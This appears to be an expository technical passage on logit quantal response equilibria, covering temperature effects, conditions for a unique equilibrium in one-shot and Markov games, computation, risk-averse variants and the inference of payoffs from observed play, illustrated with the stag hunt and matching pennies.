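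Assuming the wrong kind of equilibrium can badly distort the inferred payoffs. Suppose an observer sees Row play heads with frequency 0.894 and Column with frequency 0.313, knows which payoffs are 0, and assumes Nash play. Each player's frequencies would then have to make the other player indifferent between heads and tails. From Column's frequency, the observer would conclude that matching on heads is worth 2.2 times as much to Row as matching on tails, when the true ratio is 9. From Row's frequency, the observer would conclude that Column values one kind of mismatch 8.4 times as much as the other, when Column actually values them equally.

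### Comparing the two kinds of response

In the stag hunt, a hunter's best response jumps from Hare to Stag when the other hunter's probability of playing Stag passes 0.25. Under the logit response with τ = 1, the hunter's probability of playing Stag instead rises smoothly, from 0.27 when the other hunter never plays Stag to 0.95 when the other always does. It equals 0.5 when the other hunter plays Stag with probability 0.25, because the two actions are then equally good.

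Because every action has a positive probability in a logit equilibrium, an occasional mistake no longer rules out an otherwise good explanation. An observer who assumed Nash play had to infer strange payoffs from the record of 199 Stags and one Hare, but the true payoffs can now explain it. With those payoffs, hunters who play Stag with probability 0.995 are in a logit equilibrium at a temperature of about 0.56. *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses logit equilibria in its method for learning payoffs from observed play, partly because they allow for such mistakes.

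Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by 10 leaves its Nash equilibria unchanged, but has the same effect on its logit equilibria as dividing τ by 10. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action expects a payoff 1 higher from Stag than from Hare. At τ = 1, this hunter plays Stag 73% of the time. If the payoffs were ten times as large, the hunter would play Stag more than 99.99% of the time.

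In a mixed Nash equilibrium, a player may play equally good actions with very unequal probabilities, as Column does when playing heads 10% of the time, whereas in a logit equilibrium equally good actions have equal probabilities. If a player in a logit equilibrium plays one action more often than another, the more frequent action must have the higher expected payoff.

Nash equilibrium and QRE both assume that players have correct beliefs about one another. A player in a QRE responds to the others' actual strategies, including their mistakes. The assumption is strong, since real players may have seen only a few rounds. Osawa (2026) studies players who estimate payoffs from a sample of k opponents' actions and then respond by the logit rule. Sampling error favours actions whose estimated payoffs vary more, an advantage Osawa calls a variance premium. When the samples are large, play is close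 to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game with the premiums added to the payoffs. An observer who wrongly assumed that the players' beliefs were correct would count the premium as part of the reward.

### High and low temperatures

At very high temperatures, payoffs hardly matter and players choose uniformly at random. At very low ones, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The path between these extremes need not be direct, as matching pennies with the prize of 9 shows:

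| Temperature τ | Row plays H | Column plays H |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.104 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

As the temperature τ falls from 10 to 1, Row responds more strongly to the prize and plays heads more often. But Column also becomes more precise, and at low temperatures responds so sharply to any imbalance in Row's play that Row has to return to an even mix. For Column to play tails nine times as often as heads, the expected payoff from tails must be higher by τ log 9. This difference shrinks to 0 as τ does, so players who are never quite indifferent can still approach a mixed Nash equilibrium.

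If an action remains worse than the best one by some amount d, its probability is at most e^(−d/τ), which vanishes as τ falls to 0. In the limit, players therefore use only best actions, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria as τ falls to 0. Suppose the hare gain y were 0 instead of 1. Both hunters playing Hare would still be a Nash equilibrium, because neither could gain by switching alone. But Stag would never be worse than Hare, so each hunter would play it at least half the time at every temperature. As τ fell to 0, the probability that each hunter plays Stag would approach 1. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games the model can be used to single out one of them.

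At a positive temperature, a QRE is usually not a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, since playing each action a third of the time is both a QRE and a Nash equilibrium. QRE is therefore not a refinement of Nash equilibrium, which is a rule that keeps some Nash equilibria and discards the others. However, *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2023) uses QREs to define a refinement. It keeps the Nash equilibria that QREs approach as players become increasingly sophisticated, using the broader class of response rules from Goeree and colleagues.

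### How much a noisy player forgoes

The entropy formula limits how much payoff a player can lose through noise. The equilibrium strategy πᵢ maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, so it does at least as well by that measure as always playing the best action, which has no entropy. Hence

$$\max_a u_i(a) - \sum_a \pi_i(a)\,u_i(a) \;\le\; \tau H(\pi_i) \;\le\; \tau \log m,$$

where m is the player's number of actions. The left side is what the player could gain by switching to an exact best response. A logit QRE therefore has a Nash gap of at most τ log m, if m is the largest number of actions that any player has.

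In matching pennies at τ = 1, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. Row could gain 0.23 by always playing heads, and Column could gain 0.25 by always playing tails. With two actions, the loss can never exceed about 0.28τ, because the probability of a mistake falls fast enough, as the payoff it loses grows, to keep the average loss small.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses a bound of this kind. Its method seeks an equilibrium of the game with entropy added. At that equilibrium, the amount players could gain by deviating in the original game is limited.

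Logit and Nash strategies can be very different even when the gap in payoff is small. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and whoever claimed less also gets a bonus at the other's expense. In the Nash equilibrium, both make the lowest possible claim, because each would gain by slightly undercutting any higher one. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of the game, almost all claims in the logit equilibrium are near the top of the range. When the bonus is small compared with τ, a traveller loses little by failing to undercut. Each then expects the other to claim a lot, so a high claim makes sense.

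### Games played over time

In a Markov game, the logit response uses the total value of an action, which depends on how everyone will play from the next state onwards. For player i, the equations are

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(s,a) + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \tau \log \sum_{a_i} \exp\!\big(Q_i(s,a_i)/\tau\big),$$

The expectation is over both the other players' actions and the next state s′. The policy then follows from Q and V by the same formula as for a single noisy agent. V is a soft value function, which means it includes the entropy of the player's current and future choices as well as the rewards. In matching pennies at τ = 1, Row's expected payoff is 2.59 and the entropy of Row's strategy is 0.34, so the soft value of one round is 2.93. If the players repeat the game forever with γ = 0.9, the soft value is 29.3.

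When the game has a fixed last round, working backwards from that round gives the players' strategies. The last round is a one-shot game with its own QRE, and the values from that equilibrium become part of the payoffs in the round before. This step repeats back to the first round. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) defines its equilibria this way.

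Without a last round, all the equations have to hold at the same time. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, use these equations with τ = 1 for games in which each player moves through their own states and the other players affect only that player's rewards. They point out that earlier definitions of a Markov QRE calculated the value V differently.

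*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) develops an important alternative, the agent QRE, for games in which players move in sequence. It treats a player at each decision point as a separate agent with newly drawn payoff disturbances. Each agent knows that its later selves will make mistakes, and values the future at its expected payoff, with no entropy bonus. Since every action has positive probability, play can reach every decision point, and players respond sensibly to payoffs at all of them. As the noise vanishes, the logit version selects a sequential equilibrium, a kind of Nash equilibrium in which players' plans are optimal at every decision point.

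The prediction can change depending on how the model values later noisy choices. Suppose Row can stop and receive 1, or continue to a second choice between two actions that are also worth 1 each, with no discounting and τ = 1. In an agent QRE, continuing is worth 1, so Row continues half the time. Soft values add a bonus of log 2 for the second choice, so continuing is worth about 1.69 and Row continues two thirds of the time.

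If Row instead chose among all three actions in a single step, each would have probability one third. Soft values therefore give the same prediction for both descriptions of the game, while the agent QRE's prediction changes with the description. McKelvey and Palfrey consider this sensitivity useful and report that it matches some experiments in which people played differently when only the description of a game changed.

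Work on zero-sum games often uses a third version, in which one player's bonus is the other's loss. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), for example, adds τ times a player's own entropy to their value and subtracts τ times the opponent's. The subtraction doesn't change play in a one-shot game, because a player cannot affect the opponent's entropy, but it does in a game with several steps, because a player can steer towards states where the opponent's entropy is lower. Suppose that after Row continues, Column chooses between the two actions, and both still give Row 1. Subtracting Column's bonus makes continuing worth only 0.31 to Row.

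| Treatment of later noise | Row continues, if Row chooses next | Row continues, if Column chooses next |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (agent QRE) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bonus for own entropy (soft values) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bonus for own entropy, loss for opponent's (zero-sum form) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An observer who sees Row continue two thirds of the time when Row also makes the next choice would infer that all the actions are equally good if they used soft values, but that continuing yields a payoff 0.69 higher than stopping if they used the agent QRE.

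The limit on forgone payoff also holds in Markov games, but it grows with the horizon. The policy of a player with m actions in each state has at most log m of entropy per period, so with soft values the gain from switching to an exact best response is at most τ log m/(1 − γ). With two actions, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is about 6.9. For this bound to guarantee a Nash gap below 0.1 in the same game, the temperature τ would have to be below about 0.014. For zero-sum Markov games, *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* bounds the sum of the two players' possible gains by τ(log m + log n)/(1 − γ), where n is the opponent's number of actions.

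## When entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique

A single agent with an entropy bonus has exactly one optimal policy. For games with entropy bonuses, McKelvey and Palfrey proved that every finite game has at least one QRE, and that it has only one if the temperature is high enough. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the stronger claim that entropy-regularised responses yield "a unique, smooth equilibrium for any finite game".

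Entropy regularisation makes each player's response to the others' strategies unique. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy must be that response, and more than one combination of strategies may meet this condition.

### The stag hunt at different temperatures

Against a hunter who plays Stag with probability p, Stag's advantage over Hare is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. In a logit equilibrium, both hunters must play Stag equally often. If the first played it more often than the second, the second would be responding to the higher probability, and would therefore have to play Stag more often than the first. So a single equation describes every equilibrium:

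$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4p-1)/\tau}}.$$

| Temperature τ | Probability of Stag in each logit equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.9975 |
| 0.25 | 0.028, 0.133 and 0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.218 and almost 1 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0.25 and 1 |

At τ = 0.25, the game has one equilibrium in which both hunters almost always hunt stag and another in which both almost always hunt hare. In the hare equilibrium, each hunter plays Stag 2.8% of the time. Stag then has an expected payoff of 0.08 and Hare has 0.97, and the logit response to that difference is to play Stag 2.8% of the time.

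The two lower equilibria exist only below a temperature τ of about 0.279, where they merge at a Stag probability of p = 0.075. Equilibrium play can jump at this temperature. At τ = 0.278, two hunters can be in equilibrium while playing Stag about 7% of the time, but at τ = 0.28 the only equilibrium has them playing Stag 99.998% of the time.

### Comparing two equilibria of the same game

One identity explains why some games have several QREs and others cannot. Suppose π and π′ are both QREs of the same one-shot game, and write uᵢ(a) and uᵢ′(a) for player i's expected payoff from action a against the others' strategies in each. The logit formula implies

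$$\tau\log\pi_i(a) = u_i(a) - c_i, \qquad \tau\log\pi_i'(a) = u_i'(a) - c_i',$$

where the constants cᵢ and cᵢ′ don't depend on the action. Subtract the second equation from the first, multiply by πᵢ(a) − πᵢ′(a), and add up over the actions. The constants drop out, because each player's probabilities add up to 1 in both equilibria. Adding up over the players then gives

$$\tau\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i') = \sum_i\sum_a \big(\pi_i(a)-\pi_i'(a)\big)\big(u_i(a)-u_i'(a)\big),$$

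where

$$J(\pi_i,\pi_i') = \sum_a \big(\pi_i(a)-\pi_i'(a)\big)\big(\log\pi_i(a)-\log\pi_i'(a)\big).$$

J is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise.

The right side of the identity is positive when, on balance, players move towards actions that the others' moves have made more attractive. A game can have two different QREs only if the changes between them reinforce one another in this way. This happens in the stag hunt. If each hunter's probability of playing Stag rises by d, Stag's advantage rises by 4d for both hunters, and the right side is 8d².

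### Games of conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, the right side is always 0 because the two players' terms cancel. The left side must then be 0 too, so the two equilibria are the same. The game therefore has exactly one QRE at every positive temperature, even if it has many Nash equilibria.

The argument still works if each player's terms are multiplied by a positive weight before adding them, and if players have different temperatures. This covers the asymmetric matching pennies game, where Row gets 9 for matching on heads. If Column plays heads more often by an amount e, heads becomes more attractive to Row by 10e. If Row plays heads more often by d, heads becomes less attractive to Column by 2d. Row's term is therefore 10de and Column's is −2de, and they cancel if Row's has weight 1 and Column's has weight 5. The game therefore has only one QRE at any temperature, although it is not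 zero-sum.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) proves that the equilibrium is unique in any polymatrix game, with any number of players, if some positive weights make the players' weighted payoffs always sum to 0. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour in a network, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The individual two-player games need not be zero-sum.

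Leonardos and colleagues obtained this result by studying how players learn. In their model, players gradually shift towards actions with above-average payoffs, while the entropy term pulls them back towards an even mix. The weighted KL divergence between the QRE and current play falls at a rate equal to the left side of the identity, with each player's term multiplied by that player's weight. Play therefore converges exponentially fast to the same QRE from any starting point that gives every action positive probability.

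One of their examples is a line of players between two fixed ends, where each player wants to match the next player and differ from the previous one, and the players at the ends have fixed actions. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. The researchers simulated learning 100 times with seven players between the ends. When all seven had positive temperatures, every run ended in the same equilibrium. When only the first three had positive temperatures, the fourth and sixth players' final strategies varied between runs. A player with a temperature of 0 contributes nothing to the left side of the identity, so the identity no longer implies that the player's strategy is the same in every equilibrium.

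Yu and colleagues give a condition in terms of costs instead of payoffs. They collect all the players' costs in one matrix C, whose blocks describe how each player's costs depend on each player's strategy. If d lists all the differences between two equilibria, the right side of the identity is

$$-\,d^{\top}Cd = -\tfrac12\, d^{\top}(C+C^{\top})\,d.$$

When C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, this expression is never positive, so the equilibria must be the same. (Yu and colleagues prove this from a 1965 theorem by Rosen on games with concave payoffs, which uses a closely related condition.)

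In an ordinary game, this condition holds only if every pair of players is in a zero-sum game. The diagonal blocks of C describe how a player's costs depend on that player's own mix, beyond the average cost of the actions in it. These blocks are zero in an ordinary game, and a positive semidefinite matrix with zeros on its diagonal is zero everywhere, so C + Cᵀ can be positive semidefinite only if it is zero. The condition covers other games only when players face an extra cost for concentrating on one action, as they might on a congested road. In the stag hunt, an extra cost of 1.5 times the sum of a hunter's squared probabilities would be enough to meet the condition, though it would change the game.

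### High temperatures

For games that are not games of conflict, the identity gives a temperature above which there can be only one QRE. Measure the distance between two strategies by adding up the absolute differences in their probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, J is at least the square of this distance. The right side of the identity is limited by how strongly the players can affect one another's payoffs. If there are n players and no player's payoffs span a range wider than R, then

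$$\tau > \frac{(n-1)R}{2}$$

guarantees a unique QRE in any finite one-shot game. For the stag hunt, R is 3 and the bound is 1.5.

With two players, a sharper bound depends only on the sum S(a, b) of their payoffs. Let Δ be the largest value of

$$S(a,b) + S(a',b') - S(a,b') - S(a',b)$$

over all pairs of actions for each player. The right side of the identity is then at most Δ/8 times the sum of the two squared distances, so the QRE is unique whenever τ is above Δ/8. In a zero-sum game, Δ is 0 and any positive temperature is enough. In the stag hunt, the sums are 6 when both play Stag, 2 when both play Hare and 0 otherwise, so Δ is 8 and the bound is 1.

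The stag hunt has a unique equilibrium down to a temperature of about 0.279, so the bound is higher than necessary here. But no bound that depends only on Δ could be better. Suppose two drivers each get 2 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Δ is again 8, and one equilibrium is for both to choose each side half the time. As soon as τ falls below 1, two more appear. At τ = 0.5, the drivers may keep left with probability 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979. The stag hunt's equilibrium stays unique at lower temperatures because Stag is better than Hare against an opponent who plays each half the time, which pushes the hunters away from the region where their responses are most sensitive.

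No simple test can tell, for every game and temperature, whether the equilibrium is unique. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) says that the conditions for uniqueness had not been fully studied, and refers readers to Melo's *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria and its application to network games* for a survey.

### Games played over time

Freihaut and Ramponi cite Leonardos and colleagues for the claim that entropy regularisation gives Markov games a unique equilibrium. But the theorem of Leonardos and colleagues is about weighted zero-sum polymatrix games with a single state, while Freihaut and Ramponi study general-sum Markov games.

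The paper's own Left-or-Right game is a counterexample to uniqueness. A match gives each player 2 or 3 immediately and 1 in every later period, and a mismatch gives nothing. With γ = 0.9, the later rewards are worth 9, so a match is worth 11 or 12. The entropy bonus from later periods is the same after every outcome, so it doesn't affect the players' choices. At τ = 1, the game has one equilibrium in which both players choose Left more than 99.99% of the time, another in which both choose Right that often, and a third in which both mix almost evenly.

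The temperature needed for uniqueness rises with the horizon, because the later rewards increase the stakes of the first choice:

| Discount factor γ | Later rewards from a match | Several equilibria when τ is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 51 |

In general, there is a second effect. A change in how players act in one state changes the value of reaching it, which changes how they act in earlier states, and so on. Suppose there are two players, each has the same number of actions in every state, and the rewards span a range of at most R. A comparison of two candidate solutions, like the one that proves uniqueness for a single agent, shows that only one equilibrium in policies that depend on the current state can exist when

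$$\tau > \frac{R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the larger stakes and the other from the feedback between states. For the example above with γ = 0.9, this requires a temperature of 150, far more than necessary. At that temperature, the players' choices would hardly depend on their rewards.

If the number of actions varies between states, even a very high temperature τ may not make the equilibrium unique. Suppose all rewards are 0, and two players choose Left or Right once. If they match, each has two actions to choose from in every later period; otherwise, each has only one. Soft values include a bonus for a player's own entropy, so having two actions is worth τ log 2 per period. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a match is therefore worth 6.24τ to each player. This gives the players a reason to coordinate, and because the value of a match grows in proportion to τ,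 the game has the same three equilibria at every temperature. In these equilibria, each player chooses Left with probability 0.002, 0.5 or 0.998, respectively.

This game is zero-sum because all rewards are zero, but the entropy bonuses do not sum to zero. The equilibrium can still fail to be unique when the players have two actions in every state. Suppose that, after a mismatch, each player can either take 5 from the other or leave it in every period. At τ = 1, each takes it 99.3% of the time, so on average neither gains anything and both have very little entropy. They still prefer to coordinate, and there are again three equilibria.

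The zero-sum form from the previous section, which subtracts the opponent's entropy bonus, avoids this. Each state's game then has a single value, which changes by no more than the largest change in its payoffs. Discounting therefore makes the equation for the values a contraction, so the equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature and every discount factor below 1.

Much of Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis doesn't need the equilibrium to be unique. Their formula for the feasible rewards takes the opponent's observed policy as given, so each player faces a single-agent problem, which has a unique solution. Their bound on how estimation errors affect the rewards uses the same formula.

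Uniqueness matters for evaluating the policies that the recovered rewards would produce. For Nash play, the paper's criterion considers the worst equilibrium of the recovered game. The entropy-regularised version considers only one pair of policies, which is sufficient if there is only one equilibrium. If there are several, players trained on the recovered rewards could reach a bad one despite the guarantee on sample size. The paper's claim that entropy removes the problem of equilibrium selection also depends on uniqueness.

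### Selecting an equilibrium by lowering the temperature

Even when a game has several QREs, there is a natural way to choose one. At a very high temperature, the only equilibrium is close to uniform play. As the temperature falls, this equilibrium traces a continuous path that economists call the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey use this path to select one Nash equilibrium in almost all games.

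In the stag hunt, the branch starts at p = 0.5, passes through 0.718, 0.941 and 0.9975, and approaches 1, so it selects the equilibrium in which both hunters play Stag. The two other equilibria that appear at τ = 0.279 lie on a separate curve.

The branch doesn't always lead to the best outcome for the players. In the standard stag hunt, where Hare always gives 3 and a shared stag gives 4, Stag's advantage is 4p − 3. The probability of *Hare* in this game satisfies the same equation as the probability of Stag in the simplified game, so the branch leads to both hunters playing Hare, although each would get more if both played Stag. In symmetric two-action coordination games like these, the branch leads to the action that is better against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability.

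If both actions are equally good against such an opponent, as for the two drivers, the branch splits into three at τ = 1 and does not select an equilibrium. This is one of the exceptions to McKelvey and Palfrey's result. In other games, the branch can double back, so following it requires raising the temperature for a while before lowering it again.

Selecting an equilibrium does not show that it is unique. At τ = 0.25, two hunters who have always hunted hare have no reason to move to the principal branch. Their play is a QRE, and it is stable against small disturbances, because repeated logit responses return the probability of hunting stag to 0.028 from any starting value below 0.133. An observer who uses the principal branch is therefore assuming something about the players' history. The assumption may be reasonable if they began by choosing almost at random and gradually became more precise.

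### The cost of computing a QRE

The equilibrium is easy to find when the temperature is high. In the stag hunt at τ = 2, each substitution of p into the right side of the equation at least halves the error, so ten substitutions reduce it by a factor of more than 1,000.

This simple method can fail even when the equilibrium is unique, as it does in asymmetric matching pennies at τ = 0.1. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games. Each player first makes a trial update, then uses the resulting payoffs to make the real one. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and the number of steps hardly depends on the number of actions. The method also extends to zero-sum Markov games, and can find an approximate Nash equilibrium if the temperature is low enough.

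In general-sum games, no fast method is likely to work at every temperature. With m actions per player, a logit QRE has a Nash gap of at most τ log m, so a fast method for computing QREs at low temperatures would also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. For example, in a game with 100 actions per player, a QRE at τ = 0.002 has a Nash gap of less than 0.01. Finding approximate Nash equilibria is PPAD-hard even with two players, if the permitted gap shrinks like one over a polynomial in the number of actions. This is a worst-case result, and many games are much easier.

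Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) point out in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that how much noise is needed to make a QRE easy to compute depends on the game. This is a problem in practice because the payoffs may not be known in advance.

### Risk-averse players

Their solution is to make players cautious as well as noisy. Each player imagines an adversary who can replace the opponent's actual strategy with a worse one, but who pays a penalty for moving far from the actual strategy. In a two-player game, player i chooses a strategy to maximise

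$$\min_{q}\big[u_i(\pi_i,q) + D_i(q,\pi_{-i})\big] + \tau_i H(\pi_i),$$

where q is the imagined strategy of the opponent and Dᵢ is the penalty. A smaller penalty makes the player more cautious. If both players' strategies are optimal in this sense, they form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. The definition also allows other kinds of noise in place of entropy.

The adversaries turn the two-player game into a four-player game. Each adversary loses whatever its player gains from the payoffs, so the payoffs cancel out much as they do in a zero-sum game. Mazumdar and colleagues use this to prove that simple learning algorithms can find a risk-averse equilibrium efficiently if the product of the two players' noise parameters is large enough. The threshold depends only on the penalties, so it is the same for every payoff table.

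However, the theorem is about computation, and Mazumdar and colleagues state that it doesn't necessarily guarantee uniqueness, though they expect that a related argument would. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) give such an argument in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*. They prove that the equilibrium is unique if the four-player game is strictly monotone, which rules out the reinforcing changes that allow several QREs. Under a slightly stronger condition, a small change in the payoffs causes only a proportionally small change in the equilibrium. Neither condition depends on the payoffs.

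The same amount of noise can give a unique equilibrium in the stag hunt however large the payoffs are, because caution makes the hunters respond less to each other. When the payoffs are very large compared with the penalty, each hunter prepares for the worst the other could do. Playing Stag a quarter of the time guarantees an expected payoff of 3/4 of a unit whatever the other hunter does, and no other mix guarantees more. Both hunters therefore end up close to this mix, and neither pure equilibrium remains.

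As evidence that the model is realistic, Mazumdar and colleagues report that it can reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%, using parameters for which their theorem applies. This is a weak test because average play in a game with two players and two actions is only two numbers, while the model has four adjustable parameters (a noise level and a degree of risk aversion for each player).

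Long horizons cause difficulties here too. Zhang and Mazumdar describe their learning algorithm as having convergence guarantees for all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games, but the theorem behind it limits the discount factor. If α measures how strongly monotone the four-player game is, and each penalty is at most L times the distance between the imagined and actual strategies, the theorem requires

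$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\big(\sqrt{m_1}+\sqrt{m_2}\big)},$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the players' numbers of actions. Adding noise can't make α arbitrarily large, because the penalty must itself curve upwards at a rate of at least α while staying below L times the distance. This keeps α below about 1.41L. With two actions per player, the condition therefore never holds for a discount factor above 0.2, however noisy or cautious the players are. The theorem also requires the penalty to satisfy the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not.

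Later work still treats uniqueness as something to establish. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), for instance, defines a player's equilibrium value only for games with a unique risk-averse equilibrium.

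## How a unique equilibrium helps inference

Freihaut and Ramponi used entropy regularisation to try to avoid the problem of equilibrium selection in inverse reinforcement learning. If every reward function had exactly one equilibrium, an observer could compute the probability of any record of play, track how the equilibrium changes with the rewards, combine records from different groups, and predict play in a changed game. Each of these tasks can fail when a game has several equilibria. Economists who study competition between firms have long faced the same difficulty, and some of their methods recover payoffs without requiring a unique equilibrium.

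### The likelihood of a record

The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to the observed record. Suppose two hunters at τ = 1 choose Stag 94 times and Hare 6 times, and the observer knows that the hare gain y is 1. For each candidate stag gain x, the observer solves for the equilibrium probability of Stag, p, and computes p⁹⁴(1 − p)⁶. This likelihood is highest when x is about 2.99, where p is 0.94.

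This works because, at τ = 1 and y = 1, the game has one equilibrium for every x of at least 0. At τ = 0.25, it has three whenever x is between about 0.68 and 4.28. At x = 3, for example, the probability of Stag is 0.028, 0.133 or 0.99999, so the likelihood depends on which equilibrium the hunters were playing. De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete because it lacks a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

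An observer who doesn't know which equilibrium produced each round can write the probability of a joint action a as a mixture:

$$P(a\mid r) = \sum_k w_k \prod_i \pi_i^{(k)}(a_i).$$

Here r is the reward function, π⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th equilibrium, and the selection weight wₖ is the chance that the players play that equilibrium. The definition of a QRE does not determine the weights, so they are extra unknowns.

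Suppose the observer watches a great many pairs of hunters at τ = 0.25, for one round each. The true stag gain is 3. Half the pairs are in the equilibrium where hunters nearly always choose Hare, and half are in the one where they nearly always choose Stag. Both hunters choose Stag in 50.0% of rounds, both choose Hare in 47.3%, and they differ in 2.7%. Each row of this table fits those frequencies exactly, apart from rounding:

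| Stag gain x | Weight on hare equilibrium | Weight on middle equilibrium | Weight on stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| 1.3 | 49.4% | 0% | 50.6% |

Every stag gain from 1.3 to 3 fits with suitable weights. The observer might rule out the middle equilibrium because it is unstable, as Sweeting did in a study of radio stations that de Paula describes, but gains of 1.3 and 3 would both still fit. The observer could determine the gain by watching each pair for many rounds to see which pairs usually hunt stag.

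One way to avoid choosing weights is to pair each candidate reward function with the equilibrium that best fits the data. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, note that this estimator works well in large samples if all the data come from one equilibrium. But it requires finding every equilibrium for every candidate, which is very difficult even in fairly simple dynamic games. Another way is to estimate the weights together with the payoffs, but De Paula warns that a wrong assumption about the weights will probably distort the payoff estimates too.

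Sometimes an observer can use a fact that holds in every equilibrium. If two firms consider entering a market that can support only one, exactly one firm enters in both pure Nash equilibria, though it may be either firm. Economists have therefore estimated some entry models from only the number of firms that enter. This doesn't help with the stag hunt, because the number of players choosing Stag differs between the equilibria.

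An observer can compute the likelihood without a selection rule only if the equilibrium is unique for every reward function they consider. At τ = 0.28, the stag hunt with x = 3 has one equilibrium, but the game with x = 1 has three. An observer comparing these two candidates therefore still needs a selection rule, even if the true game has x = 3.

The observer could consider only reward functions that guarantee a unique equilibrium. Yu and colleagues restrict their search this way, using a condition on the cost matrix. They mainly want to design tolls and subsidies that encourage certain behaviour, and a designer can choose a game with a predictable outcome. But an observer has to infer the payoffs of an existing game, which may not meet the condition. The stag hunt violates it, so a restricted search would never find that game's true payoffs.

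### How the equilibrium moves with the rewards

Many algorithms improve a guess about the rewards in small steps, so they need to know how a small change in the rewards would change the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, differentiating the equilibrium equation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{p}{\dfrac{\tau}{p(1-p)} - (x+y)}.$$

At τ = 1, x = 3 and y = 1, this is about 0.07, so raising x from 3 to 3.1 raises the probability of Stag from 0.941 to 0.947. The formula fails only when its denominator is 0, in which case the equilibrium equations are called singular. With more players and actions, a matrix replaces the denominator, and the equations are singular when the matrix has no inverse.

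At τ = 0.25, the effect of the stag gain on the hunters' choices depends on the equilibrium. In the middle equilibrium, the derivative at x = 3 is −0.07, so a higher stag gain makes the hunters choose Stag less often. In the hare equilibrium, the derivative is 0.005, so they choose it slightly more often. An algorithm whose solver finds different equilibria at different steps could therefore receive contradictory update directions.

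The hare equilibrium also disappears suddenly, at about x = 4.28. The probability of Stag in it rises from 2.8% at x = 3 to 3.7% at x = 4, and reaches 5.0% at that point, where its derivative grows without limit. In the only equilibrium left, both hunters choose Stag almost every time.

A derivative can exist without a unique equilibrium, as it does for the hare equilibrium at x = 3. Uniqueness also doesn't quite guarantee a derivative. The two drivers choosing a side of the road still have only one equilibrium at τ = 1, but the equations are singular there. If the payoff for both keeping left increased from 2 to 2.01, each driver's probability of keeping left would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6.

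When the equilibrium is unique and its equations are non-singular for every candidate reward, the equilibrium changes smoothly as the reward varies. Yu and colleagues list non-singularity as a separate assumption, but it follows from their uniqueness condition. Two-player zero-sum games also have a unique equilibrium and non-singular equations at every positive temperature.

### Combining records from different groups

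Records of play are often short, so an observer may want to combine several. If two groups have the same payoffs and temperature, and their game has only one equilibrium, they must use the same strategies. The observer can then treat their records as one longer record.

Now take two groups of hunters at τ = 0.25 who have the same payoffs but have settled into different equilibria. The observer knows that y is 1 and finds x from the equilibrium equation

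$$px - (1-p)y = \tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Record | Frequency of Stag | Right side of the equation | Inferred x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.0278 | −0.889 | 3.0 |
| Second group | 0.999994 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.514 | 0.014 | 0.97 |

Each group's own record gives the right answer, although the second group's would have to be extremely long because its hunters choose Hare only about six times in a million. The pooled record gives a stag gain of 0.97, which would make hunting stag together worth slightly less than hunting hare together. This is wrong because it assumes that hunters face an opponent who plays Stag 51% of the time, and no hunter in either group does. With the true payoffs, a hunter facing such an opponent would choose Stag 98.6% of the time.

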